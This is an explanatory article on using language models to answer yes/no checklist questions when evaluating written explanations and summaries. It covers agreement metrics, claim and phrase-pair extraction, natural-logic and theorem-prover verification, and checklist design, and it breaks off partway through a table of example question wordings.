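# Checking Text with Yes/No Questions Answered by a Language Model: How It Works and How Reliable It Is

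## The task, and how agreement is measured

Evaluators use yes/no questions to judge writing that has no single correct wording, such as a summary or an explanation. They list the requirements that a good text should meet and ask about each one, instead of asking a reader how good the text is overall. Since about 2023, language models have increasingly answered these questions in place of people. A checker is a language model, together with its prompt, that answers them. The questions that apply to one text make up its checklist, which many papers call a rubric. Developers use checkers to compare AI models, filter data and reward models during training, so a checker's mistakes can affect whatever they build on its answers.

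### One explanation, three ways to judge it

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provides written explanations for a large set of labelled sentence pairs. The label is "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if the first rules the second out, and "neutral" otherwise. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick, and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The pair is labelled "contradiction", with the explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

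When a model produces both a label and an explanation, a program can check the label by comparing it with the stored one. The explanation is harder to check because it can be worded in many ways, and even a bad one can contain all the right words. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, a standard score that counts the word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Their neural network's explanations scored 22.4 and another human annotator's scored 22.5, so by this measure the network wrote about as well as a person. But when the researchers read the network's output for the first 100 test pairs, they found that only about 35% of the explanations were correct among the 80 pairs with a correct label. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task.

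That leaves human annotators as the obvious choice. Camburu and colleagues graded explanations from 0 to 1, giving k/n when an explanation named k of the n arguments the pair required. They also graded 1,000 of the explanations people had written for the collection and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment pairs. Annotators had an incentive to keep their answers short, and often gave one argument where the pair needed several.

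A language model can read the text instead and give it a single overall score, such as 3 out of 5, without answering separate questions. This is quick to set up, but a reader cannot tell from a 3 which argument is missing, and two raters can give the same 3 for different reasons.

The remaining option is to have the model answer several yes/no questions, which brings back something like k/n grading in automatic form. For the explanation about the stick, an evaluator might ask:

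- Does the explanation mention that the adult holds a stick?
- Does it connect the stick with being empty-handed?
- Is it true that a person who holds a stick is not empty-handed?
- Does that fact support the label "contradiction"?

A "no" to the third question points to a false statement, while a "no" to the fourth points to one that may be true but does not justify the label. However, somebody has to write the questions, and the checker can only catch problems the questions cover.

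The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a single judgement of the whole text "holistic", separate graded scores for separate qualities "analytic", and yes/no criteria "atomic".

### Where the method comes from

The current practice grew out of a few projects from 2023 and 2024. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 5 on one quality at a time, such as coherence. Each rating still covered the whole summary. GPT-4 tended to return the same whole number repeatedly, so *G-EVAL* averaged 20 sampled ratings. For example, twelve 3s and eight 4s give 3.4.

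In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke biographies into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and counted the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each and scored 58%. Human annotation cost $4 per biography. An automatic version estimated a model's score with an error below 2%, but that is the error in an average over many claims, where wrong "supported" and wrong "not supported" judgments cancel out.

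*INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions and scores a model by the fraction of questions answered "yes". A request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews with a closing summary became eight questions, and a single two-sentence review was enough for a "no" on the question about length. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Evaluating each new model costs about $2.10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the checker.

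### Measures for yes/no answers

Researchers usually test whether a checker is right by comparing its answers with human labels, the yes or no answers that human annotators settled on. Settling on a label can take a lot of work. For a benchmark of research reports and coding sessions, Peng, Qi and colleagues had two groups label every item independently, then went back to the evidence wherever the groups disagreed (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, 2026).

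Take 100 answers from an imaginary checker, set against human labels:

| | Checker answers yes | Checker answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Human label yes | 85 | 5 |
| Human label no | 5 | 5 |

The checker matches the human label 90 times out of 100, a raw agreement of 0.90. But it identifies only five of the ten unmet requirements, as the bottom row shows.

Two rates measure accuracy separately for met and unmet requirements. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of met requirements that the checker marks as met, here 85 out of 90, or 94%. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 72%. A checker that always answers yes would also reach 90% accuracy on these data, but its TPR would be 100% and its TNR 0%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as expected from a coin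 toss.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly lenient or mostly strict. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on short science answers, each with a checklist of ten elements. Zhu constructed the answers, and so knew without human labelling which elements each one contained. The model rejected 0.1% of the elements that were present and accepted 10.4% of those that were absent, giving a TPR of 99.9%, a TNR of 89.6% and a balanced accuracy of about 95%. Nearly all the errors were lenient, and answers scored on average almost half a point too high out of ten. The TNR is also less certain than the TPR. The interval around the 10.4% runs from 5.5% to 15.5%, because the usable answers came from only 13 questions.

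Cohen's kappa approaches the lopsided table differently, by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table above, the human label and the checker's answer are each "yes" 90% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would both be yes in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and both be no in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the checker that always answers yes.

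The same raw agreement can therefore produce very different kappas. The two groups of annotators in the study by Peng and colleagues agreed on 90.4% of items, almost the same as in the table, but their kappa was 0.81. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.50, as an even mix of yes and no answers would produce. So a kappa is hard to interpret unless you know how common each answer was.

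Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human choice 84.8% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.49. They read gaps of this size as a sign that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell better answers from worse ones. Part of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. With two equally common outcomes and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.70. On RewardBench, where each pair has one preferred answer in a randomly chosen position, the same model had 94.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.88.

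Kappa can also measure agreement between people. Qin and colleagues asked three experts to judge answers to 50 instructions, first with a rating from 1 to 5 and then with yes/no questions, and compared which of two models each expert had placed ahead. A version of kappa for several raters was 0.28 with the ratings and 0.53 with the questions. The experts always gave the ratings first, so some of the improvement may come from reading the same answers a second time.

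### Measures for scores and rankings

When a checklist or a model gives a text an overall score instead of a yes or no, researchers usually compare the scores with human ratings using rank correlation. This measures how closely the scores and the ratings put the texts in the same order. It ranges from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order.

Spearman's version uses the distance d between the two ranks of each text. For n texts without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)). If people rank five texts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model swaps the top two, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Kendall's tau counts pairs of texts. The model puts nine of the ten pairs in the same order as people do and reverses one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, one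 study's Spearman correlation is not directly comparable with another's tau.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of summaries had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, and a tau of 0.418. When they used whole-number ratings instead of averaged ones, Spearman fell slightly, to 0.502, while tau rose to 0.446. They attribute the rise to the many ties among whole-number ratings and warn that it does not reflect better judgement.

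Rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. A model that scores every text 20 points too high can still have a perfect correlation, which matters a great deal if texts are held to a fixed pass mark. Even when the correlation is close to 1, the rankings can differ in places. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had three language models give overall scores to the output of 16 others. The three rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.986, but the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank, and the judges disagreed about first place.

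### Consistency and correctness

A checker that always answers yes is perfectly consistent, because it gives the same answer every time a question is repeated, but it is correct only when the right answer is yes. Consistency is much easier to measure than correctness because it requires no human labels.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured how consistently models score the same answer and how well their scores agree with people's. Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 short answers three times from 0 to 100, and nine people also scored the answers. Llama gave exactly the same number all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. The Spearman correlation with the average human score was only 0.26 for Llama and 0.30 for Qwen. The people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so disagreement among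 them cannot explain the models' low correlations. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

Both models date from 2024, but the pattern has not vanished with much stronger ones. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal reasoning that GPT-5.4 had written about cases before the European Court of Human Rights. The models' ratings were internally consistent but only weakly aligned with those of three trained law students. The study covers only 22 cases. The students and models also answered a simpler question, whether each of four expected steps was present, and both said yes nearly every time. Because so few steps were missing, high agreement on that question is little evidence of whether a model would notice a missing step.

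A judge can also make the same error consistently. Norman and colleagues showed judges pairs of answers in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would pick the first answer shown half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 12.5, although both had a repeat reliability above 0.95. Averaging more runs of the same prompt removes random noise but not this kind of bias.

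Some statistics that appear to measure the checker mostly measure the test. KR-20, which comes from educational testing, measures whether texts that pass one item on a test tend to pass the others. Zhu got a KR-20 of 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and 0.523 for the error-free answers. In simulations with the error rate fixed at the model's 4.7%, changing only how much the texts differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the model's answers with the known answers was far more informative. It showed that 25 of the model's 85 errors fell on five of the 130 checklist questions, so an evaluator can see which questions to rewrite first.

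## Extracting phrase pairs and claims from a free-text explanation

Someone had to read the explanation and identify its claims before writing the question "Is it true that a person who holds a stick is not empty-handed?" To check thousands of explanations, a program has to do this step too. It takes the source text and the explanation and returns a list of units, each small enough for one question. A unit can be a phrase pair, which is two short stretches of text and the relation claimed between them in the explanation, or a single claim, like those Min and colleagues took from biographies.

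### A violin is an instrument

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example from e-SNLI. The first sentence is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background," and the second is "A woman is playing an instrument." The label is "entailment", and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument."

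To get phrase pairs, an evaluator gives a model the two sentences, the explanation and an empty form with three fields. The model copies a phrase into the first and last fields and picks a relation for the middle one. The violin explanation fills one row. The explanation about the stick from the previous section needs two, because it reasons in two steps:

| Explanation | First phrase | Relation | Second phrase |
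|---|---|---|---|
| A violin is an instrument | violin | is a kind of | instrument |
| Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed | holds a stick | implies | using hands |
| (same explanation) | using hands | rules out | empty-handed |

The order of the phrases matters because a violin is a kind of instrument, but not the other way around. Once a program has the pair, it can ask a checker whether the relation is true and whether it supports the label. It can also test without a model whether the pair connects the two sentences. Here it does, because "violin" occurs in the first and "instrument" in the second.

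This worked case is an illustration. Researchers have tested extraction and yes/no questions separately, but apparently nobody has published a test in which a program extracts phrase pairs from explanations and a language model then answers yes/no questions about them.

A closed list of options keeps the relation field uniform. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a prompt with two words and a person's explanation of how they are connected. The model must choose one relation from a list that includes "part of", "synonym" and "antonym". "Violin" and "instrument" would fall under the option for words at different levels of a taxonomy. The prompt's "none of the above" option is worth copying because it means the model doesn't have to choose a relation that fits badly. The instruction to rely solely on the explanation is also worth copying. Without it, a model that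 already knows what a violin is could fill in the correct relation even if the explanation asserted a wrong one.

e-SNLI suits this treatment because of how people wrote its explanations. As *NILE* (2020) describes, annotators first highlighted the words in the two sentences that could explain the label, and then wrote an explanation using those words. A program can therefore recover many of the phrases by looking for stretches of the explanation that also occur in the sentences, which is the approach of *Lost in Interpretation* (2026). String matching is cheap, but it finds phrases and not relations, and it would miss an explanation that said "fiddle" for "violin". *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) gives the job to a model instead. One of its prompts has the model reproduce the first sentence with the most important parts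 highlighted, and the other has it black out whatever entails or contradicts the second sentence.

Explanations written by language models can be much wordier. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B explains why a text about two children laughing with each other entails "children laugh". Its explanation takes three sentences, but only the link from "laughing with each other" to "laugh" matters. The rest notes that "children laugh" leaves out the children's clothing, and restates the verdict. If a program turned every sentence into a unit, most of the questions would be about padding.

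Braun and Kunz (2024), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Framework for the Analysis of Self-Rationalising Models*, checked whether such explanations contain phrase pairs. Three people read 100 explanations that GPT-3.5 had written for e-SNLI items. They marked which phrases each explanation mentioned (the subject, verb, object, location or clothing) and whether it related any of them to each other. The raters judged that 84.2% of the explanations related phrases to each other. They agreed fairly well on which phrases an explanation mentioned (kappa 0.64), but much less on whether it related them (kappa 0.32).

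The lopsided mix of answers, which can depress kappa as the previous section showed, doesn't seem to fully explain the low kappa here. The raters said "yes" even more often when asked whether the explanation supported the label, for 96.8% of the explanations, and on that question their kappa was 0.86. So people may disagree about what counts as relating two phrases, and an extraction prompt would have to define it. The 84.2% also comes from relatively simple material, because Braun and Kunz discarded sentences with more than one subject, verb or object, which left 30.8% of the data.

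The raters judged 86.3% of the explanations factually correct, about ten points below the share that supported the label. Their agreement on correctness was low, but the gap suggests that a fair number of explanations supported the right label with something false. An evaluator therefore needs to ask separately whether each pair is true and whether it supports the label.

### Pun words, causes and effects

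A complete explanation of a pun fits an even tighter format, with four fields: the pun word, the alternative word, and the meaning of each. In "Life is a puzzle, look here for the missing peace", the pun word is "peace" and the alternative word is "piece". Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, had three annotators check explanations of 200 puns for each field. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87. Their task was close to a checklist over phrase pairs, except that people answered the questions instead of a language model.

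The results for puns on similar-sounding words show what separate fields can reveal:

| Writer of the explanation | Mentions the pun word | Mentions the alternative word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 55% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 90% |
| People | 97% | 97% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always found the word printed in the pun but missed the unprinted one almost half the time. The gap was already small for the strongest of these models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

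Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, avoid extraction by having the model fill in a form. The model answers whether a text contains a pun and, if so, lists the two words and, in one version, their meanings. This works only when the evaluator controls how the explanation is written, and filling in the form can change the model's judgement. They measured detection with F1, a score that falls both when a model misses puns and when it reports puns that aren't there. On 256 newly annotated texts, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 81.0 to 86.9 when it had to name the two words. On an older public collection, it fell from 92.8 to 87.3.

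Cause-and-effect pairs are harder to pick out because they can be almost any length. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately 13 open models extract them from texts on medicine, finance and general topics. Their human annotators took the smallest continuous phrase that fully expressed the cause or the effect, left out linking words such as "because", and split "A causes B and C" into two pairs. These rules would also work for explanations.

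The best extractor, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, averaged 47.1% over eight types of text. Texts with several pairs were particularly hard. On single sentences that stated their causal links explicitly, the model scored 42.6% when there was one pair and 23.9% when there were more.

Anuyah and colleagues also sorted this model's outputs by type of error. Missing pairs accounted for 35.7% of outputs, invented content for 4.5%, and pairs with cause and effect swapped for 4.1%. Each of these would do different damage in a yes/no check:

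- A missing pair produces no question, so the checker never sees the problem and the text may look better than it is.
- An invented pair can earn a "no" for something the text never asserted.
- A swapped pair would turn the violin explanation into "an instrument is a kind of violin", and a perfectly accurate checker would reject it.

The 47.1% is a poor guide to how a current leading model would perform, because the 13 models all date from 2025 or earlier and have at most about 70 billion parameters. Output limits also distort some of the scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was the best of the 13 at detecting whether a text contained a causal link, but it scored only 2.5% on extraction. Anuyah and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek models' low extraction scores largely to reasoning that used up the permitted output before an answer appeared.

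### Zero-NatVer: chunks, relations and a verdict

Zero-NatVer, a fact-checking system presented in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024), is the automatic method closest to the full procedure. It extracts units, asks yes/no questions about them and computes a verdict, but its pairs come from a claim and the evidence for it rather than from an explanation.

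One of its examples is the claim "Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens, was published before The Pickwick Papers." The evidence dates *Oliver Twist* to 1837 and *The Pickwick Papers* to 1836.

First, the model splits the claim into chunks. At each step, the software lets it only copy the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the claim or start a new line, so it cannot drop or invent a word. Here the chunks are "Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens", "was published before" and "The Pickwick Papers".

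Next, the model writes out the evidence that belongs with each chunk, under a looser restriction. It may not use words that occur only in the claim, but it can still produce words that occur in neither text. Strong and colleagues found at least one token from outside the evidence in 12.4% of chunks, and their program deletes such text afterwards. They had also tried allowing only words from the evidence, but the model was then less able to combine information from separate parts of the text. The model also writes a short comment on each pair. A keyword search then checks the comment for signs that the evidence supports or refutes the chunk.

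The third step assigns a relation to each pair. Zero-NatVer treats the two phrases as sets and uses five relations. In the table, the questions come from Strong and colleagues, and the word pairs are simple illustrations:

| Relation | Meaning for sets x and y | Example of a question | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x and y are the same | Is X a paraphrase of Y? | sofa, couch |
| Forward entailment | x lies inside y | Given the premise X does the hypothesis Y hold? | violin, instrument |
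| Reverse entailment | y lies inside x | Does the expression Y entail X? | instrument, violin |
| Negation | no overlap, and together they cover everything | Is the phrase X a negation of Y? | moving, not moving |
| Alternation | no overlap, but something lies outside both | Does X exclude Y? | violin, trumpet |

The comment from the previous step narrows the list. If the evidence supports the chunk, for instance, only equivalence and forward entailment remain. The model then answers ten differently worded questions for each remaining relation. The score of a relation is a weighted average of the model's probabilities of "yes":

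score = w₁ × P(yes to question 1) + … + w₁₀ × P(yes to question 10)

The weights add up to 1 and are larger for questions that the model answers with more confidence. A relation is a candidate if its score exceeds 0.5. If there are several candidates, the system chooses one by a fixed order of priority. If there are none, it treats the phrases as unrelated.

Finally, an automaton processes the relations from left to right, updating a provisional verdict after each one. In the example, the evidence supports the first chunk but conflicts with "was published before", which changes the verdict to "refuted". The match on "The Pickwick Papers" leaves that verdict unchanged. Once the verdict is "not enough information", later relations cannot change it.

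The machine is needed because the relation between two phrases doesn't determine the relation between the sentences that contain them. "A woman is playing a violin" entails "A woman is playing an instrument", but "Nobody is playing a violin" does not entail "Nobody is playing an instrument", although the phrase pair is the same.

Small chunks also lose context. A model given only "was published before", two titles and two dates will have trouble telling which book the phrase is about. The comments preserve some of this context because the model had the whole claim when it wrote them. When Strong and colleagues removed the signals taken from the comments, average accuracy on four English datasets fell by 6.8 percentage points. Using one question wording per relation instead of ten lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, as did lifting the restrictions on which words the model could write.

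Braun and Kunz give a starker example of lost context. They built a system to compare with GPT-3.5, using a grammar parser to split sentences into parts such as subject, verb and object. In one item, a man "tries to get himself into shape on a treadmill", and the second sentence describes a man exercising. The system kept only "get" as the verb and produced the statement "get is the same as exercising". The full phrase "get himself into shape" would have made a sensible pair with "exercising".

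### From single claims to the whole sentence

Claims keep more context than phrase pairs because each one is a complete statement. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split the second sentence of each pair into claims and set out how the labels of the claims should relate to the label of the whole:

- If the label is "entailment", the first sentence must entail every claim.
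- If it is "contradiction", the first sentence must contradict at least one claim.
- If it is "neutral", at least one claim must be neutral, and the others must be neutral or entailed.

In one example from Srikanth and Rudinger, the first sentence describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower down a street, and the second says that two men cut grass by hand. The first sentence entails the claim that there are two people. It contradicts the claims that they are men and that they cut the grass by hand, so the overall label is "contradiction". Srikanth and Rudinger also label the claim that people are cutting grass as entailed. That label is debatable because the mower is on a street, so even small claims are not always easy to label.

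Six models each labelled 1,000 sentence pairs, first as wholes and then claim by claim, counting only the claims that the model itself accepted as following from the second sentence. GPT-4o broke the rules least often, on 12% of the pairs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo broke them on 26%. Violations were more common where the label for the whole pair was wrong. GPT-4o broke the rules on 10% of the pairs it had labelled correctly and 25% of those it had labelled incorrectly, while for Llama 3 8B the figures were 12% and 59%. A broken rule is therefore a useful sign that the label may be wrong, and detecting one requires no human labels.

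The contradiction rule has an exception when the first sentence is compatible with each claim alone but not with all of them together. Suppose the first sentence says that either Ana or Ben has an umbrella, but not both, and the second says that Ana has one and Ben has one. The first sentence is neutral towards each claim alone, so the claim labels would suggest "neutral", but the correct label is "contradiction".

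The splitting can also go wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger used Llama 3 8B to split sentences into claims, and the model turned "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee" into eight. One of them, that the thing people are trying to get is "down", misreads the phrase "get down" and doesn't follow from the sentence. Others overlap, such as "There are people climbing" and "There are people climbing a tree".

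Overlap between claims doesn't affect rules that depend on "every" or "at least one", but it can change a score based on the share of supported claims, like the one in the 2023 biography study. The first sentence entails three of the seven valid claims about the brothers, or 43%. If "There are people climbing" is removed because it adds nothing to the longer claim, the sentence entails two of six, or 33%.

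A second model and a human reader can remove bad claims. For another part of the study, Srikanth and Rudinger filtered the claims with a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, and one of the two researchers then judged 95.7% of the remaining claims valid. Such filtering catches invented claims, but it cannot restore anything the splitting left out.

Splitting also made the final label less accurate for all six models. When Srikanth and Rudinger derived the overall label from the claim labels, accuracy was 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points lower than when the models labelled the whole pair directly. GPT-4o fell from 88.5% to 81.9%.

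Zero-NatVer's results are more mixed. With Llama 3 8B, it averaged 59.9% accuracy on four English fact-checking datasets, well above the 51.0% of an earlier system of the same kind using the same model. But simply asking Llama 3 8B for a verdict averaged 62.7%, with higher accuracy than Zero-NatVer on two datasets and lower accuracy on the other two. Strong and colleagues point out that Llama 3 may have seen some of the datasets in training, which would favour asking it directly.

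None of these models is newer than 2024, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes on the small units. On this evidence, though, splitting is useful mainly because it shows where an error is. A reader who disagrees with the verdict on *Oliver Twist* can go straight to "was published before" and check the two dates.

### Translation into formal logic

A theorem prover is a program that tests mechanically whether a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions. It can replace the yes/no questions about whether an explanation supports its label, provided that a language model first translates everything into logical formulas. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built a system of this kind called Explanation-Refiner. In the violin case, the explanation becomes a rule:

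∀x. Violin(x) → Instrument(x)

This means "anything that is a violin is an instrument", which is the phrase pair in stricter notation. The first sentence becomes a set of assumptions: there is a woman, a violin, and an event of playing in which the woman acts on the violin. The second sentence becomes the goal of showing that a woman is playing an instrument. The prover applies the rule to the violin and reaches the goal.

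A proof does not show that the explanation is true, because the prover assumes the rule is true. If the explanation said that a violin is a vegetable, the prover could derive that the woman is playing a vegetable. In the stick example, a proof would show whether the fact supports the label, which is the fourth question, but the third question, whether the fact is true, would need a separate check.

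When a proof fails, the system sends the failed step back to the language model, which rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to ten times. The second system, Faithful-Refiner (Quan et al., 2025), adds a grammatical analysis before the translation, several checks after it, and more detailed feedback. Both papers used about 100 examples from each of three collections. Two of these, QASC and WorldTree, contain science questions whose explanations are usually longer than one sentence.

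| System and model | e-SNLI, before and after rewriting | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

The higher figures are for rewritten explanations, so they are little evidence of the quality of the originals. The lower figures are for the originals, but they don't mean that most were bad. In one e-SNLI item, the first sentence describes a man and a woman sitting on a park bench, the second is "People outside", and the explanation is that a man and woman are at the park. Readers would accept this, but the prover rejected it because the formulas didn't include the fact that a park is outdoors. Some of the other initial failures were due to syntax errors in the translation.

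The translation is the weak point of the method. A prover can detect a missing bracket but not a well-formed formula that means something different from the English. Quan and colleagues give the example of a formula that covers all animals when only some are mammals. Faithful-Refiner uses a language model to look for these quantifier errors, which are mistakes in how many things a statement covers.

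When Quan and colleagues switched that check off, human reviewers found quantifier errors in 16% of the DeepSeek-V3 formal translations they sampled for e-SNLI, 35% for QASC and 38% for WorldTree. Yet the success rates barely changed, rising from 95% to 96% for e-SNLI and from 90% to 93% for QASC. A high rate of completed proofs is therefore no evidence that the formulas capture the meaning of the explanations.

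Contradictory formulas are a related danger, since anything follows from a contradiction. Faithful-Refiner checks for them by running the prover to try to derive a falsehood from the assumptions. If the prover succeeds, the model has to revise the formulas.

The evaluator also has to choose a logic. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, note that ordinary first-order logic, used in the violin rule, cannot infer from a duty to hand in an assignment that handing it in is permitted, unless someone adds a rule saying so. A logic designed for obligations allows this inference without an added rule. They compared four logics on 103 examples, nearly half of them about bioethics. GPT-4o with one of the obligation logics did best, with 77.7% of explanations verified after at most three rewrites. First-order logic verified fewer explanations overall, but it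 produced fewer malformed formulas than the more elaborate logics and did best on the commonsense examples adapted from e-SNLI.

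## Turning requirements into yes/no questions

After a program extracts the pair "violin" and "instrument", someone still has to decide what to ask about it. Evaluators usually start with a standard too vague to check, such as "the explanation should be clear and correct", and need to turn it into questions that two careful readers would answer the same way.

### CheckEval: from "fluency" to a question about spelling

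Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, describe a procedure for summaries and chatbot replies that divides this work between people and a model.

People first choose the dimensions of quality and break each one into sub-dimensions. For summaries, Lee and colleagues followed the definitions in SummEval, a collection of human ratings, where fluency covers formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They found that models often strayed from such definitions when proposing sub-dimensions on their own, for example by confusing fluency with coherence. A checklist with that mistake would not measure what the human raters rated.

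Next, people write a seed question for each sub-dimension, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" Such a question is easier to answer consistently than one about how well the sentence follows grammar rules.

GPT-4o then expands the seed questions in two ways. In diversification, it approaches the sub-dimension from another angle, turning the spelling question into one about whether all sentences are complete. In elaboration, it makes the question more specific, turning it into one about whether proper nouns are spelled correctly. Both methods start from the seed question rather than from each other's output, which limits how far the new questions can drift from it.

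Even so, the two examples show what can go wrong. Sentence fragments have little to do with spelling. A misspelt name, meanwhile, earns a "no" on both the seed question and the elaborated one, so a single mistake counts twice. GPT-4o therefore filters the whole pool, keeping a question only if it passes three tests:

- "Yes" means that the text is better. "Does the summary contain spelling mistakes?" would fail.
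- The question fits the original definition of its dimension.
- No other question in the pool asks the same thing.

Lee and colleagues found that the checklist's scores correlated better with human ratings after filtering, and they also had annotators grade the questions. They did not directly measure whether the filter removed the right questions.

### A new checklist for each task

One checklist can serve every summary because summaries share most of their requirements, but requests for a hotel review and a table of chemical elements share very few. TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore has a model write a separate checklist from each instruction and then answer its questions. Chen and colleagues group TICK with checklists made up of explicit constraints taken from the task.

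BinEval, the method in *Ask, Don't Judge*, also automates the writing of the questions. It uses a fixed "meta-prompt" to have a model turn the task prompt into small yes/no questions. A model then answers each question separately for each text. CheckEval instead puts several questions into one prompt, because in a pilot test this made no noticeable difference to performance.

For example, a prompt in *DecIF* (2025) instructs the model to find every requirement on content, format, style, factual accuracy and logical consistency, including unstated ones, and to write one yes/no question for each. The model must add no explanation or context, which keeps the list short but leaves nowhere to define a word like "formal".

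If every checker writes its own list, two checkers can disagree because they asked different questions. An evaluator can prevent this by freezing the list before grading starts. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) does this for 12,553 unsolved research questions in biomedicine. For each question, a strong model drafts five to eight criteria of four types: facts the answer must mention, uncertainties it must acknowledge, claims it must back with evidence, and things it must avoid.

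One question is whether therapies aimed at the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. The answer must name a particular protein mechanism as a target, acknowledge that no such therapy has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid calling any such therapy proven. The judge can also answer "partial", so the checklist is not strictly yes/no.

Jeong found that model judges agreed much more closely when they used frozen checklists than when they gave free-form scores. But freezing a checklist also preserves any mistakes in it, and judges that share a bad question can agree on a wrong result. For instance, the requirement about Alzheimer's trials would become false once such a trial began.

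### What makes a question answerable

A good question asks about one condition, the text contains the evidence needed to answer it, and any comparison has a fixed reference.

Peng and colleagues applied similar rules when they built their benchmark of research reports and coding sessions. They started with requirements that people had written or validated, and audited 300 of them. They then removed requirements that depended on personal preference or missing information, combined several independent conditions, or could not be labelled using the available evidence. One problem was a requirement for the "most up-to-date" information with no date or source to compare against. Adding a cut-off date would make it checkable.

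About 6% of the requirements were ambiguous or unverifiable. Longer checklists are more likely to include at least one of these. If each question had an independent 6% chance of being unusable, a checklist of ten would contain at least one unusable question 46% of the time.

The prompt that generates the questions can easily prevent some of these faults. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), for example, prompts the model to split requests joined by words such as "and" or "while", and to remove ambiguous pronouns so that each condition makes sense alone.

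Explanations are easiest to check when what they explain is written down exactly. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) had models write plain English explanations of logical rules from databases. One rule was that if a rocket engine uses hydrogen peroxide as its oxidizer, NPO Energomash manufactured it. A correct explanation includes every part of the rule in the right logical order, so annotators could count the entities and relations that were missing from an explanation or made up. They rated separately whether the rule itself made sense, because an explanation can be correct even when the rule is silly.

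The violin explanation has no such rule to compare it with, so the questions have to supply the reference. Here are four illustrative questions, each with a bad and a better wording:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Bad wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Did the program extract the pair correctly? | Does the explanation mention the right words? | Does the explanation assert that a violin is a kind of instrument? |
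| Is the relation true? | Is the explanation accurate and relevant? | Is every violin a musical instrument? |
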